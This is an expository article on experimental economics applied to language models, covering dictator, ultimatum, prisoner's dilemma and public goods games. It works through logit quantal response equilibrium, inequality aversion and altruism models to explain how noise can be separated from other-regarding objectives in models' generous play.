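# Noise or concern for others: why language models depart from payoff-maximizing play

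## The games, the payoff-maximizing benchmark and how language models are trained

Economists and computer scientists now test language models, which are computer programs that generate text, with the small money games that economists have long used to study people. The models often play generously. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it had $10 to split with another AI model and that both would get nothing if the other model rejected the split. It offered about $9.17. In separate runs, they asked it for the smallest share it would accept as the other player, and it answered about 24 cents. Both numbers are averages from regressions on repeated runs. If the other player would have accepted the same minimum, the model offered almost $9 more than it needed to.

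The offer may be a mistake by a player that otherwise tries to maximize its own money, or a deliberate choice by a player that places some value on the other side's money. Experimental economists have debated these same two explanations of human generosity for decades. Both treat $9.17 as a departure from the payoff-maximizing benchmark, which is the play one would predict if each player cared only about its own stated payoff, made no mistakes and expected the same of the others. The word "stated" matters for language models because their payoff is a number in the instructions, and they receive no money afterwards.

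### Four games

In the **dictator game**, one player, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Giving g dollars leaves the dictator with 10 − g dollars, which is largest at g = 0. A payoff-maximizing dictator therefore keeps everything and doesn't need to predict anything about the other player.

In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder x dollars out of $10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the remaining 10 − x dollars; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. We can find the payoff-maximizing benchmark by backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. Suppose offers come in whole dollars. A payoff-maximizing responder accepts any offer of $1 or more, because refusing would leave it with nothing, and is indifferent between accepting and refusing $0. The proposer foresees this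 and offers $1, or $0 if it expects an indifferent responder to accept.

That argument depends on backward induction. Nash equilibrium is a weaker requirement, under which each player's plan need only be a best reply to the other's, and Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that every possible offer can satisfy it. If the responder plans to refuse anything under $6, the proposer's best offer is $6, and the plan costs the responder nothing as long as the proposer makes that offer. Backward induction rules out the plan because a responder who was actually offered $2 would do better to take it.

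The proposer's benchmark also depends on what it expects the responder to accept, and a selfish proposer will offer more if it thinks a low offer is likely to be rejected. If it thinks a $1 offer has a 30% chance of being accepted and a $5 offer is certain to be accepted, the low offer is worth 0.3 × $9 = $2.70 on average and the even split is worth $5, so the even split is the selfish choice. Llama's offer is harder to explain this way. Keeping 83 cents for certain is better than offering an even split only if the proposer thinks the chance that the responder accepts $5 is below about one in six.

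In the **prisoner's dilemma** two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, used eight versions. With their experimental currency read as cents, one version pays each player as follows:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $5.00 | $0.90 |
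| Defect | $6.00 | $2.00 |

Defecting earns a player $1 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and $1.10 more if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it pays more whatever the other player does. The benchmark is that both players defect and get $2 each, although they would get $5 each if both cooperated. In the general form, T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector, with T > R > P > S. Gächter and colleagues also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation gives the pair more in total than one player exploiting the other.

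The **linear public goods game** extends the same conflict to a group. Each of N players holds an endowment of ω tokens and puts some number x of them into a common pot, and every member then receives a fraction β of the whole pot, whether or not they paid in. Player i earns

π_i = ω − x_i + β(x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N).

The fraction β is the marginal per-capita return. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, the endowment is 20 tokens, β is 0.3 and the smaller groups have ten members. A player gets back 0.3 for each token contributed, a loss of 0.7 whatever the others do, so contributing nothing is the dominant strategy. But each contributed token returns 3 to the group. Each player ends with 60 tokens if all ten contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything does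 best, with 74.

These derivations assume a single round. When the same players meet again, a selfish player may cooperate early to keep the partner cooperating, which is why Gächter and colleagues studied only one-shot games.

People depart from all four predictions. In the dictator games that the economist Christoph Engel pooled in 2011, 64% of dictators gave something. A later reanalysis, listed under *Dictator games* in FORRT's catalogue of replications, upheld his results with the important exception that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 37 papers and found that proposers offered an average of 40% of the money and responders refused 16% of offers. Across the eight prisoner's dilemmas of Gächter and colleagues, 28 to 49% of students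 and 40 to 64% of online workers cooperated. For public goods games, the review *Aging and wisdom* cites a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which people contributed an average of 37.7% of their endowment; contributions usually start higher than that and fall over the rounds.

### How a language model is made and queried

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a network of adjustable numbers, often billions of them, on a very large body of text. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The result of this stage is a base model, which continues documents. Given the rules of the ultimatum game and a question about them, a base model may produce an answer, but it may just as well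 produce a second exam question or the discussion section of an economics paper, since all of these follow such passages in real text.

Supervised fine-tuning turns the base model into one that answers requests. Developers collect requests paired with good replies, many written by people for this purpose, and continue the same next-token training on these examples.

Preference training usually comes next. Raters compare several replies to one request and mark the one they prefer. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score well with that network, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Some methods learn from the comparisons directly, without a second network, and in others a language model replaces the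 human raters. Raters mostly judge whether a reply is helpful, polite and harmless, and few of the requests involve bargaining. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that this training could still produce a habit of giving, even though nobody asked for one. Their experiment cannot settle the point, because all six of their models had some training beyond text prediction and they had no base model for comparison.

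To have a trained model play a game, an experimenter writes the rules into a prompt, asks for a choice and reads the number from the reply. The experimenter repeats the same prompt many times, normally starting each run from an empty context so that nothing carries over from earlier runs.

The replies can differ between runs because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Sampling temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i a score z_i, then at temperature τ the software draws that token with probability

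p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ).

If a model has only two possible replies, "5" and "1", and "5" scores one point higher, it replies "5" in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1. The share is 88% at a temperature of 0.5 and 62% at 2, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. So a low temperature makes a model repeat its highest-scoring reply, even if another reply would be more profitable. If the highest-scoring reply is "give $9", the model will give $9 every time. Temperature is therefore different from precision (λ), which measures how strongly choices follow differences in payoff. The experimenter sets the temperature, whereas an economist estimates precision from the choices afterwards.

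Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often turn this on or off or limit its length. The model generates this reasoning token by token, like any other text, and its final answer depends on it. A model that has just worked through the backward induction may well make a lower offer than one that answers at once. Developers strengthen this reasoning ability largely by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, which is a different kind of reward from a rater's approval.

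### Error, concern for others, and the rival explanations

The noise explanation holds that a player wants the highest payoff for itself but sometimes fails to pick the option that gives it. Goeree and colleagues work with models in which mistakes that lose the player little are more likely than mistakes that lose it a lot. How much more likely depends on the precision parameter in a logit formula. The player chooses uniformly at random when precision is zero and always takes the best option when precision is infinite. In the dictator game, a $5 gift costs five times as much as a $1 gift, so a noisy selfish dictator should make small gifts more often than large ones.

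The alternative to noise is an other-regarding objective, which means that the player ranks outcomes in a stable way and the other player's payoff affects the ranking. A dictator with such an objective gives because it prefers that the other player have some of the money, and it would give again if asked to reconsider. The term implies nothing about whether the player feels anything.

A single gift of $3 could come from error or from concern for the recipient, but changing the conditions can help tell them apart. If the stakes rise from $10 to $10,000, a mistaken gift becomes very costly, so generosity that comes from error should shrink towards the benchmark. A player who wants an even split has no comparable reason to change the share, though some objectives could weigh large sums differently. If the recipient is replaced by a program with no use for money, errors should continue as before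 because the player's own payoffs are the same, but a player concerned for the recipient's welfare no longer has that reason to give. Rewording the game without changing the payoffs gives neither kind of player a reason to change its play, provided it reads both versions correctly. The two accounts differ most clearly when choices become more precise. If a stronger model or more reasoning has this effect, a noisy selfish dictator converges on giving nothing, while an other-regarding one converges on its preferred gift. For a firm that lets a model bargain on its behalf, better reasoning would therefore remove generosity caused by error but make generosity that comes from the model's objective more consistent.

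Other explanations compete with these two, including a player's beliefs about what the other player will do. A proposer may give a lot because it believes a low offer might be refused, and the reasons models gave in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment rely heavily on this risk. Beliefs alone cannot explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because defection earns more whatever the other player does. Yet students who expected the other player to cooperate also cooperated more (Gächter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.48), so expectations there probably act together with some wish to match the other player's choice.

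A prompt's wording may also affect how a model plays. Asking a model to "distribute" money may lead it to draw on training text about sharing, whatever the payoffs are. In experiments with people, Gächter and colleagues guarded against a similar effect by labelling the choices "A" and "B" and shuffling the labels. When asked to advise a person who had $10 to split with an AI, Llama 3.3 70B recommended offering only about 7%, although that prompt also changes who stands to gain.

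The last is misunderstanding, where a player chooses sensibly for a different game from the one described. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, 504 of 616 people put money into the pot even when the rest of their group were computers and no human could benefit. On average, they contributed 41% of what they had.

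## Choice noise and what it predicts

A selfish player who makes mistakes will sometimes give money away. Whether mistakes can explain a set of gifts depends on how often such a player would make each gift. To model this, economists borrowed from psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter. People were rarely wrong when one light was much brighter, but their answers came closer to chance as the difference shrank. Economists assume the same pattern for payoffs, so mistakes that lose a little money are more common than mistakes that lose a lot.

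### The logit rule

Suppose a player has several options and option j has an expected payoff of π_j. Under the logit rule, the player chooses option j with probability

P_j = exp(λπ_j) / Σ_k exp(λπ_k),

where λ is the precision. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ)), where Δ is how much more the first one pays. At λ = 1 per dollar, a player picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it pays $1 more and 99.3% of the time if it pays $5 more. At λ = 0 the payoffs drop out of the formula, which is why choices are then uniformly random. The formula has the same form as the one for sampling temperature, with payoffs in place of token scores.

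The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. A λ of 0.2 with payoffs in dollars describes the same behavior as a λ of 0.002 with payoffs in cents, so two estimates are comparable only if the payoffs are on the same scale. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) fitted λ to the play of language models. Partly because λ depends on the payoff scale, they declined to treat their estimates as a general measure of each model's rationality.

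### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the expected payoff of an option depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) assumes that each player chooses by a noisy rule such as the logit and expects the others to do the same. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes in their own choices but correctly predict the probability that others will choose each option.

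The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how this works. Cooperating costs a player $1.00 if the other player cooperates and $1.10 if the other defects. If the other cooperates with probability p, the average cost is 1.10 − 0.10p dollars. When both players have the same precision and behave alike, p must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1.10 − 0.10p))).

The unknown p appears on both sides because each player's cooperation depends on the cooperation it expects. A solution is a fixed point, meaning that putting p into the right-hand side gives p back. To find it at λ = 1, we can start by assuming that a player expects the other to cooperate half the time. The formula then gives a cooperation rate of 25.9%. Putting 25.9% back in gives 25.5%, and further rounds stay there. The equilibrium rate is 44.7% at λ = 0.2 and 1.2% at λ = 4.

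McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium exists and that, under the logit rule, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish. In the prisoner's dilemma, that Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. The payoff-maximizing benchmark is thus the limiting case of infinite precision.

### A selfish dictator who makes mistakes

The dictator game needs no fixed point because the other player does nothing. A dictator who gives x dollars out of $10 keeps 10 − x, so under the logit rule the probability of giving x is proportional to exp(−λx). With gifts in whole dollars, the formula gives the following results:

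| λ (per dollar) | Average gift | Share giving nothing | Share giving exactly $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.00 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.2 | $3.15 | 20.4% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | $1.50 | 39.5% | 3.2% |
| 1 | $0.58 | 63.2% | 0.4% |

At λ = 0.2, these dictators give away almost a third of the money even though they place no value on the recipient's payoff. About 80% of them give something, compared with 64% in the human experiments that Engel pooled. An average gift of $3 or a finding that most dictators give therefore cannot rule out noise.

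The distribution of gifts is more informative. At any precision above zero, the most common gift is nothing, and each larger gift is rarer than the one before. This also holds for a group of selfish dictators with different precisions, because the sum of several declining distributions also declines. If many dictators give exactly half and few give $3 or $4, the logit rule with a selfish objective is wrong, whatever the value of λ.

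### Why errors look generous

Noise makes these dictators generous only because the benchmark is zero. A dictator cannot give less than nothing, so every mistake is a gift.

The same thing happens in the public goods game described earlier, where a player has 20 tokens and loses 0.7 for each one contributed. At λ = 0.1 per token, a selfish player contributes 7.5 tokens on average, or 38% of the endowment. This almost exactly matches the average in the 27 studies of people mentioned earlier, but only by coincidence, since those studies used different payoffs. If the experimenter raises the return so that the player gains 0.7 for each token contributed, the benchmark becomes 20 tokens. The same player then contributes 12.5 on average, so errors now make the player look less cooperative than the benchmark.

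Goeree and colleagues give a related example in which the benchmark lies between the extremes. Each member of a group can pay 0.2 to ensure that everyone receives 0.8, and only one needs to volunteer. In one Nash equilibrium of the two-player game, each player volunteers 75% of the time, and errors push this rate down towards one half. With twelve players, the corresponding rate is about 12%, and errors push it up. So noise does not inherently make players more helpful. In these games it moves choices towards the middle of the available range, although in some coordination games it can push them towards an extreme.

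In the prisoner's dilemma, the middle is a cooperation rate of 50%. Defection always has the higher payoff, so a selfish player with any positive precision defects more often than it cooperates. Goeree and colleagues acknowledge that this prediction is weak, because every cooperation rate below 50% fits some value of λ. The rates that Gächter and colleagues observed among students, 28 to 49%, are all within that range, but the highest rate among their online workers, 64%, is above it.

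The available options matter for the same reason. Suppose dictators may also take up to $10 that belongs to the other player. At λ = 0.2, selfish dictators take $5.80 on average, and only about 10% give anything. People give less when they can take, but noisy selfish choice would reduce giving too, so that finding alone doesn't show that they were responding to a change in what seems fair.

### The ultimatum game with a noisy responder

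In the ultimatum game, the responder decides after seeing the offer. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extends the equilibrium to games like this by having each player choose noisily whenever it moves, given what has already happened. A selfish responder offered x dollars compares x with the $0 it would get by refusing, and accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λx)). It accepts an offer of $0 half the time, because accepting and refusing pay the same, and accepts every positive offer more than half the time. Noise in selfish choices therefore could not explain responders refusing most offers of $1 or $2.

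The proposer expects these errors. Offering x earns 10 − x multiplied by the chance of acceptance. The table shows the results when both players have λ = 1:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's expected payoff | Share of proposers making the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 | 4% |
| $1 | 73% | $6.58 | 21% |
| $2 | 88% | $7.05 | 34% |
| $3 | 95% | $6.67 | 23% |
| $4 | 98% | $5.89 | 11% |
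| $5 | 99% | $4.97 | 4% |
| More than $5 | Over 99% | Under $4 | 3% |

A selfish proposer's best offer is $2, twice what it would offer a responder who never made mistakes. Refusing $1 costs the responder only $1, so responders make that mistake fairly often, and each refusal costs the proposer $9. Offering $2 makes a refusal less likely. The proposer's own errors spread its offers around $2 and raise the average to $2.39, because there is more room for error above $2 than below it.

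How far can this go? Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, show that the best offer first rises and then falls as precision increases. For a $10 pie, it is zero up to λ = 0.2, because a responder this noisy hardly reacts to the offer and paying more buys little extra acceptance. Above that value, the best offer x solves

λ(10 − x) = 1 + exp(λx).

The solution peaks at $2.18, when λ is about 0.59. It falls at higher λ because a more precise responder will almost certainly accept even a small offer. A selfish responder's errors therefore never justify offering more than about 22% of the pie. This limit doesn't depend on the proposer's precision, which affects how tightly offers cluster around the best one.

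The average offer can be much higher than the proposer's best offer. When both players have λ = 0.2, offers average $4.07, although $0 is the most common. Responders then refuse 32% of offers. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people offered 40% of the pie on average and refused offers half as often. At λ = 1 the refusal rate is 13%, closer to the human figure, but offers average only 24% of the pie. A single value of λ cannot match both the average offer and the refusal rate found among people, though separate values for proposers and responders might.

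Even then, the average offer cannot exceed $5. Each offer below $5 earns the proposer more than the offer equally far above $5, so a noisy proposer makes the lower one more often. This kind of noise cannot produce Llama 3.3 70B's average of about $9.17 unless the model also had badly mistaken beliefs about what the other side would accept.

The predictions change if responders name a minimum acceptable offer before they see the proposer's offer, which is how Araujo and Uhlig questioned language models. At zero precision, a responder is equally likely to name any minimum from $0 to $10, so its chance of accepting rises steadily with the offer, and the proposer's best offer is half the pie. Yi (2005), in *Quantal-response equilibrium models of the ultimatum bargaining game*, found that in this version any offer between zero and an equal split can be the proposer's best reply. A cluster of even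 splits is therefore weaker evidence against noise when responders commit to a minimum than when they react to an offer.

The minimums that responders set provide another test. A higher minimum can only lose a selfish responder money, so Akdeniz and van Veelen derive that $0 should be the most common minimum and that each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it. A group of responders who mostly ask for $3 or $4 would contradict this prediction.

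### Higher stakes should reduce errors

Increasing payoffs tenfold while λ stays the same has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. If the pie for the dictator with λ = 0.2 rises from $10 to $100, with gifts now in steps of $10, the share who keep everything rises from 20% to 86%. The average gift falls from 31% of the pie (about $3.10) to less than 2% (under $2).

This prediction depends on the errors staying the same size. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) doubt that they always do. A 25-cent error, they note, is unlikely in a decision about pennies but would be common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred and choices remained just as variable. A rule that makes the probability of an option proportional to its payoff, or to a power of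 it, fitted those choices better than the logit.

Under the simplest rule of this kind, a dictator with $10 keeps all of it with probability 10/55, gives $1 with probability 9/55, and so on. The average gift is $3. With $100 and steps of $10, the average is $30, which is still 30% of the total. So if dictators give the same share at high stakes, we can reject the logit rule with a fixed λ, but not every account based on errors. The shape of the distribution is a more dependable test, because zero is the most common gift under both rules.

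The two rules do differ if the experimenter pays the dictator a separate $10 fee and the dictator counts it as part of the payoff. The logit predictions do not change, because payoff differences stay the same. Under the proportional rule, the average gift out of the original $10 rises to $4.33, because ending up with $20 instead of $19 is a smaller relative improvement than ending up with $10 instead of $9.

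### Whether quantal response can fit anything

Quantal response equilibrium can fit any behavior if the errors are unrestricted, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

Their argument starts from how McKelvey and Palfrey model a mistake. The player adds a random shock to the payoff of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The shocks average zero, so on average no option looks better than it is. If the shocks to different options are independent and come from the same extreme-value distribution, which is a type of bell-shaped distribution, the choices follow the logit rule. But the general definition of the equilibrium doesn't require these conditions.

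Suppose a selfish player chooses between $1 and $2. The $2 option never receives a shock. The shock to the $1 option is +$2 in 90% of cases and −$18 in the other 10%, so it averages zero. In 90% of cases, the $1 option appears to be worth $3, and the player takes it. Goeree and colleagues use a construction of this kind to show that the worse option can be chosen with any probability below one. Haile and colleagues proved the general result for every simultaneous-move game with finitely many strategies. It holds if the shocks are independent but differently distributed, as in this example, and also if they are identically distributed but correlated.

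Haile and colleagues criticized researchers for treating a good fit as support for quantal response without checking how much behavior their assumptions ruled out, but did not conclude that the theory is wrong. Every application they knew of assumed independent shocks with a common distribution, which does rule out some behavior, though it may rule out very little in a game with two options. Researchers also often estimated a new λ for each version of an experiment, which gives up the prediction about stakes, because a falling λ can offset any rise in payoffs.

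Replying to an earlier draft, Goeree and colleagues set the shocks aside and put four conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the probabilities must change smoothly as payoffs change. If an option's expected payoff rises while the others stay the same, the player must choose it more often. The player must also choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than options with lower ones. An equilibrium that meets these conditions is a regular quantal response equilibrium.

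These conditions rule out many outcomes in some games. In one example, the first player wins if both players make the same choice and the second wins if they differ, but the first player earns 9 for matching on one option and 1 for matching on the other. An outcome is described by how often each player chooses the first option, and only one sixth of the possible pairs of frequencies are consistent with a regular equilibrium.

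The fourth condition alone implies several of the predictions above, so they don't depend on the logit formula. Selfish dictators must give $0 more often than $1, and $1 more often than $2. Selfish players in the prisoner's dilemma must cooperate less than half the time. Selfish responders must accept each positive offer more often than they refuse it.

The condition also rules out a peak in offers at the even split in the ultimatum game, provided the responder sees the offer before deciding. The responder accepts $0 half the time, which gives the proposer $5 on average. An offer of $5 earns slightly less because some responders refuse it by mistake, so selfish proposers should offer $0 more often than $5. Unlike this result, the 22% limit on the best offer depends on the logit rule.

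Goeree and colleagues also showed that behavior is regular if swapping the shocks between options leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so that no option is more exposed to errors than another. This condition could fail in practice. If players are drawn to $5 because it is a round number, they err toward it whatever it pays, and a peak at half may reflect that habit rather than concern for the other player.

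Haile and colleagues recommended comparing behavior across games while holding the distribution of the shocks fixed. Raising a dictator's stakes increases the payoff from keeping everything more than the payoff from any gift. If the distribution is fixed, the share of dictators who give nothing therefore cannot fall as the stakes rise, and neither can the share who give at most 10% or at most 20%. The stakes prediction thus applies well beyond the logit, although Haile and colleagues accept that a fixed distribution is a strong assumption if the shocks grow with the sums involved.

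The choice between noise and concern for others as an explanation depends partly on what the shocks represent. Goeree and colleagues say that shocks may stand for perception errors, but also for differences between people in altruism or envy. Haile and colleagues likewise allow them to include parts of a player's utility that the economist left out. A dictator whose shock makes an even split attractive every time it plays has a stable preference for the even split. That preference is not noise or a mistake in the ordinary sense, even if it enters the model as a shock.

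## Other-regarding objectives, and why one game cannot separate them from noise

A player in the dictator game who prefers an even split every time has an objective that a selfish utility function leaves out. Economists have proposed several such objectives, in which the player values the other player's money, the total payoff, equality, the act of giving, or responding in kind to the other player's behavior. Each objective predicts different behavior in some game, but in any one game several of them can produce the same gift, and so can error.

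### A weight on the other player's money

The simplest objective is a weighted sum of the two payoffs,

u = (1 − a) × own payoff + a × other player's payoff,

where a is the altruism weight. In the dictator game, giving away a dollar costs 1 − a in utility and brings back a. A dictator who makes no mistakes therefore keeps everything if a is below one half and gives everything if a is above it. A weight of 0.3 has no effect on a $10 dictator game, but it does if gifts grow on the way. If each dollar given is worth $3 to the recipient, giving pays whenever 3a exceeds 1 − a, so any weight above 0.25 is enough.

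In a public goods game with four players and a return of 0.5, each token contributed costs the contributor 0.5 and pays 0.5 to each of the other three, or 1.5 in total. Contributing raises utility if 1.5a exceeds 0.5(1 − a), so a must again be above 0.25. This calculation adds up the other players' payoffs. Breitmoser (2012), in *Modeling choice and estimating utility in simple experimental games*, averages them instead, which would raise the threshold to 0.5. Altruism weights from group games are comparable only if they were calculated using the same convention.

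In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player with a weight above 0.20 cooperates with a cooperator, and one with a weight above 0.22 cooperates even with a defector.

Concern for the total payoff is the special case in which a is exactly one half. Such a player values a dollar equally whoever gets it, so it is indifferent between all gifts out of a fixed $10. It gives everything if the recipient gets more than the player gives up, and nothing if the recipient gets less.

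None of this explains why responders refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. Refusing lowers both payoffs, so a responder with any weight between zero and one accepts every positive offer. A spiteful responder, with a negative weight, might refuse low offers (at a = −0.25, those below $1.67), but it would also never give anything as a dictator.

### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted one utility function that could explain both gifts and refusals. For two players it is

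u = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0).

A player loses α units of utility for each dollar it is behind and β units for each dollar it is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that being behind lowers utility at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β is at least zero and below one. At β = 1, a player who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce its lead. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind will pay $1 to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

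A responder offered x dollars out of $10, with x below $5, is 10 − 2x dollars behind if it accepts. Accepting is worth x − α(10 − 2x) and refusing is worth zero, so the responder refuses offers below

10α / (1 + 2α).

The threshold is $2.00 at α = 1/3, $2.50 at α = 0.5 and $4.44 at α = 4. It never reaches $5, so this responder always accepts an even split.

Up to an even split, each dollar a dictator gives costs it $1 and reduces its lead by $2, so giving raises its utility only if 2β exceeds 1. It therefore gives $5 if β is above one half and nothing if β is below. An inequality-averse dictator never gives more than half, because it would lose more money and also fall behind. The same limit applies to offers in the ultimatum game if the proposer knows that the responder will accept $5. Inequality aversion therefore cannot explain the offer of about $9.17 that Araujo and Uhlig recorded from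 Llama 3.3 70B. Even with α as low as 0.1, keeping 83 cents while the responder gets $9.17 is no better for the proposer than both getting nothing.

In one dictator experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 20% gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. They accept that this refutes the linear version of their model, which predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, and suggest that people's dislike of being ahead grows faster than the lead. If this dislike lowers a dictator's utility by 0.05 times the square of the lead, for example, the best gift is $2.50. Adding errors to the linear version would also produce gifts between $0 and $5, so we can't tell from intermediate gifts which change is right.

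In social dilemmas, an inequality-averse player is more selective than an altruist about when it cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it cooperates with a cooperator if β exceeds 0.20 but never with a defector, since that would cost it money and leave it with less than the defector. In the four-person public goods game, it contributes only if β exceeds 0.5 and enough others contribute. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions a single selfish member can bring everyone's contributions down to zero, even if the others care a lot about equality.

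An inequality-averse player can also look entirely selfish in one game, so selfish-looking play there does not prove a selfish objective. Fehr and Schmidt consider a market in which several proposers make offers to one responder, who may accept only the highest. At least two proposers then offer the entire sum, whatever their α and β. No proposer can prevent an unequal outcome by offering less, so each would rather outbid the others. In experiments with nine proposers, play reached this result after five or six rounds in all four countries studied.

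### Reciprocity and warm glow

A responder who refuses $1 when the proposer keeps $9 may dislike being $8 behind, or may want to punish the proposer for a mean offer. Charness and Rabin (2002) argue in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* that most standard games cannot separate these motives, because the only way to reduce inequality at a cost to both players is also a way to retaliate.

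Their own utility function weights the other player's payoff by ρ when the player is ahead and by σ when it is behind, and both weights fall by θ if the other player has misbehaved. When θ is zero, setting ρ equal to σ gives a fixed altruism weight, and setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives inequality aversion. A positive θ adds reciprocity, which means treating others better or worse depending on how they have behaved.

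Suppose a responder has ρ = σ = 0 and θ = 0.5. It is selfish until someone treats it unfairly, and then it puts a weight of −0.5 on that person's payoff. If it regards low offers as unfair, it refuses anything below $2.50, as does an inequality-averse responder with α = 0.5. If a lottery chooses the offer instead, the inequality-averse responder still refuses $1, because accepting would leave it just as far behind, but the reciprocal responder accepts because nobody has mistreated it.

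*Why social preferences matter* defines reciprocity to exclude any expectation of future material gain, which distinguishes it from selfish cooperation in repeated games.

Charness and Rabin ran 29 small games with 467 participants. About half of the participants gave up a little money to raise the total payoff even when this increased inequality, which contradicts inequality aversion. Participants lowered the other player's payoff at no gain to themselves more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it. Charness and Rabin don't claim to have disproved inequality aversion, partly because Fehr and Schmidt's theory requires only about 40% of people to be inequality averse.

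Warm glow is value that a player places on the act of giving, whatever the gift does for the recipient. One simple version is

u = own payoff + 4 × ln(1 + gift).

This dictator gives $3 out of $10 because giving another dollar would add less warm glow than it costs. The gift stays at $3 whether each dollar given is worth $1, $3 or nothing to the recipient, but it would change if giving cost the dictator more or less.

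The table compares how players with these objectives would act if they made no mistakes. The last two columns show whether the player, as responder, would accept an offer of $1 out of $10.

| Objective | Gift out of $10 | Gift if each $1 becomes $3 | Proposer offers $1 | Lottery picks $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | $0 | $0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Altruism weight, a = 0.3 | $0 | $10 | Accepts | Accepts |
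| Total payoff | Any amount | $10 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Inequality aversion, α = β = 0.6 | $5 | $2.50 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Warm glow, as above | $3 | $3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Reciprocity, θ = 0.5 | $0 | $0 | Refuses | Accepts |

Tripling the value of gifts makes the altruist give more, but it makes the inequality-averse dictator give less, because a gift of $2.50 now leaves both players with $7.50.

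### The same gifts from two different players

Now let the altruist make mistakes. Under the logit rule from the previous section, the probability of a gift depends on its utility multiplied by the precision λ. For a dictator with $10 and an altruism weight a, the utility of giving x is

(1 − a)(10 − x) + ax = 10(1 − a) − (1 − 2a)x.

The term 10(1 − a) is the same for every gift, so it cancels when we turn utilities into probabilities. What remains is

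P(x) proportional to exp(−λ(1 − 2a)x).

The two parameters affect the dictator's choices only through the product λ(1 − 2a). A selfish dictator with λ = 0.2 and a = 0 has a product of 0.2. So does an altruist with λ = 0.5 and a = 0.3, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and so does one with λ = 2 and a = 0.45. All three choose each possible gift with the same probability, giving $3.15 on average and nothing 20.4% of the time. This is an identification problem, meaning that different parameter values imply exactly the same data. More rounds of this game would give a more precise estimate of the product, but would not identify either parameter.

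Raising the stakes doesn't help separate noise from concern for others. The tenfold increase that made the selfish dictator in the previous section much less generous has exactly the same effect on this altruist, and any altruist with a weight below one half would also give a smaller share.

We can separate them by changing what the gift is worth to the recipient while leaving the dictator's cost alone. If each dollar given becomes k dollars for the recipient, the formula becomes

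P(x) proportional to exp(−λ(1 − a − ka)x).

The selfish dictator has a = 0, so k drops out and its gifts don't change. For the altruist with a = 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.4 at k = 1 but −0.2 at k = 3, so larger gifts become more likely than smaller ones.

| Value to recipient of each $1 given | Selfish dictator: average gift | Selfish dictator: gives over $5 | Altruist: average gift | Altruist: gives over $5 |
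|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $3.15 | 21% | $2.60 | 15% |
| $1 | $3.15 | 21% | $3.15 | 21% |
| $3 | $3.15 | 21% | $5.98 | 59% |

With two values of k, we can solve for both λ and a. Let c₁ be the rate at which probabilities fall with the size of the gift when k = 1, and c₃ the rate when k = 3. The formula gives c₁ = λ(1 − 2a) and c₃ = λ(1 − 4a), so λa = (c₁ − c₃)/2 and λ = c₁ + 2λa. For the altruist, c₁ is 0.2 and c₃ is −0.1, so λa is 0.15, λ is 0.2 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.5, and a is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3.

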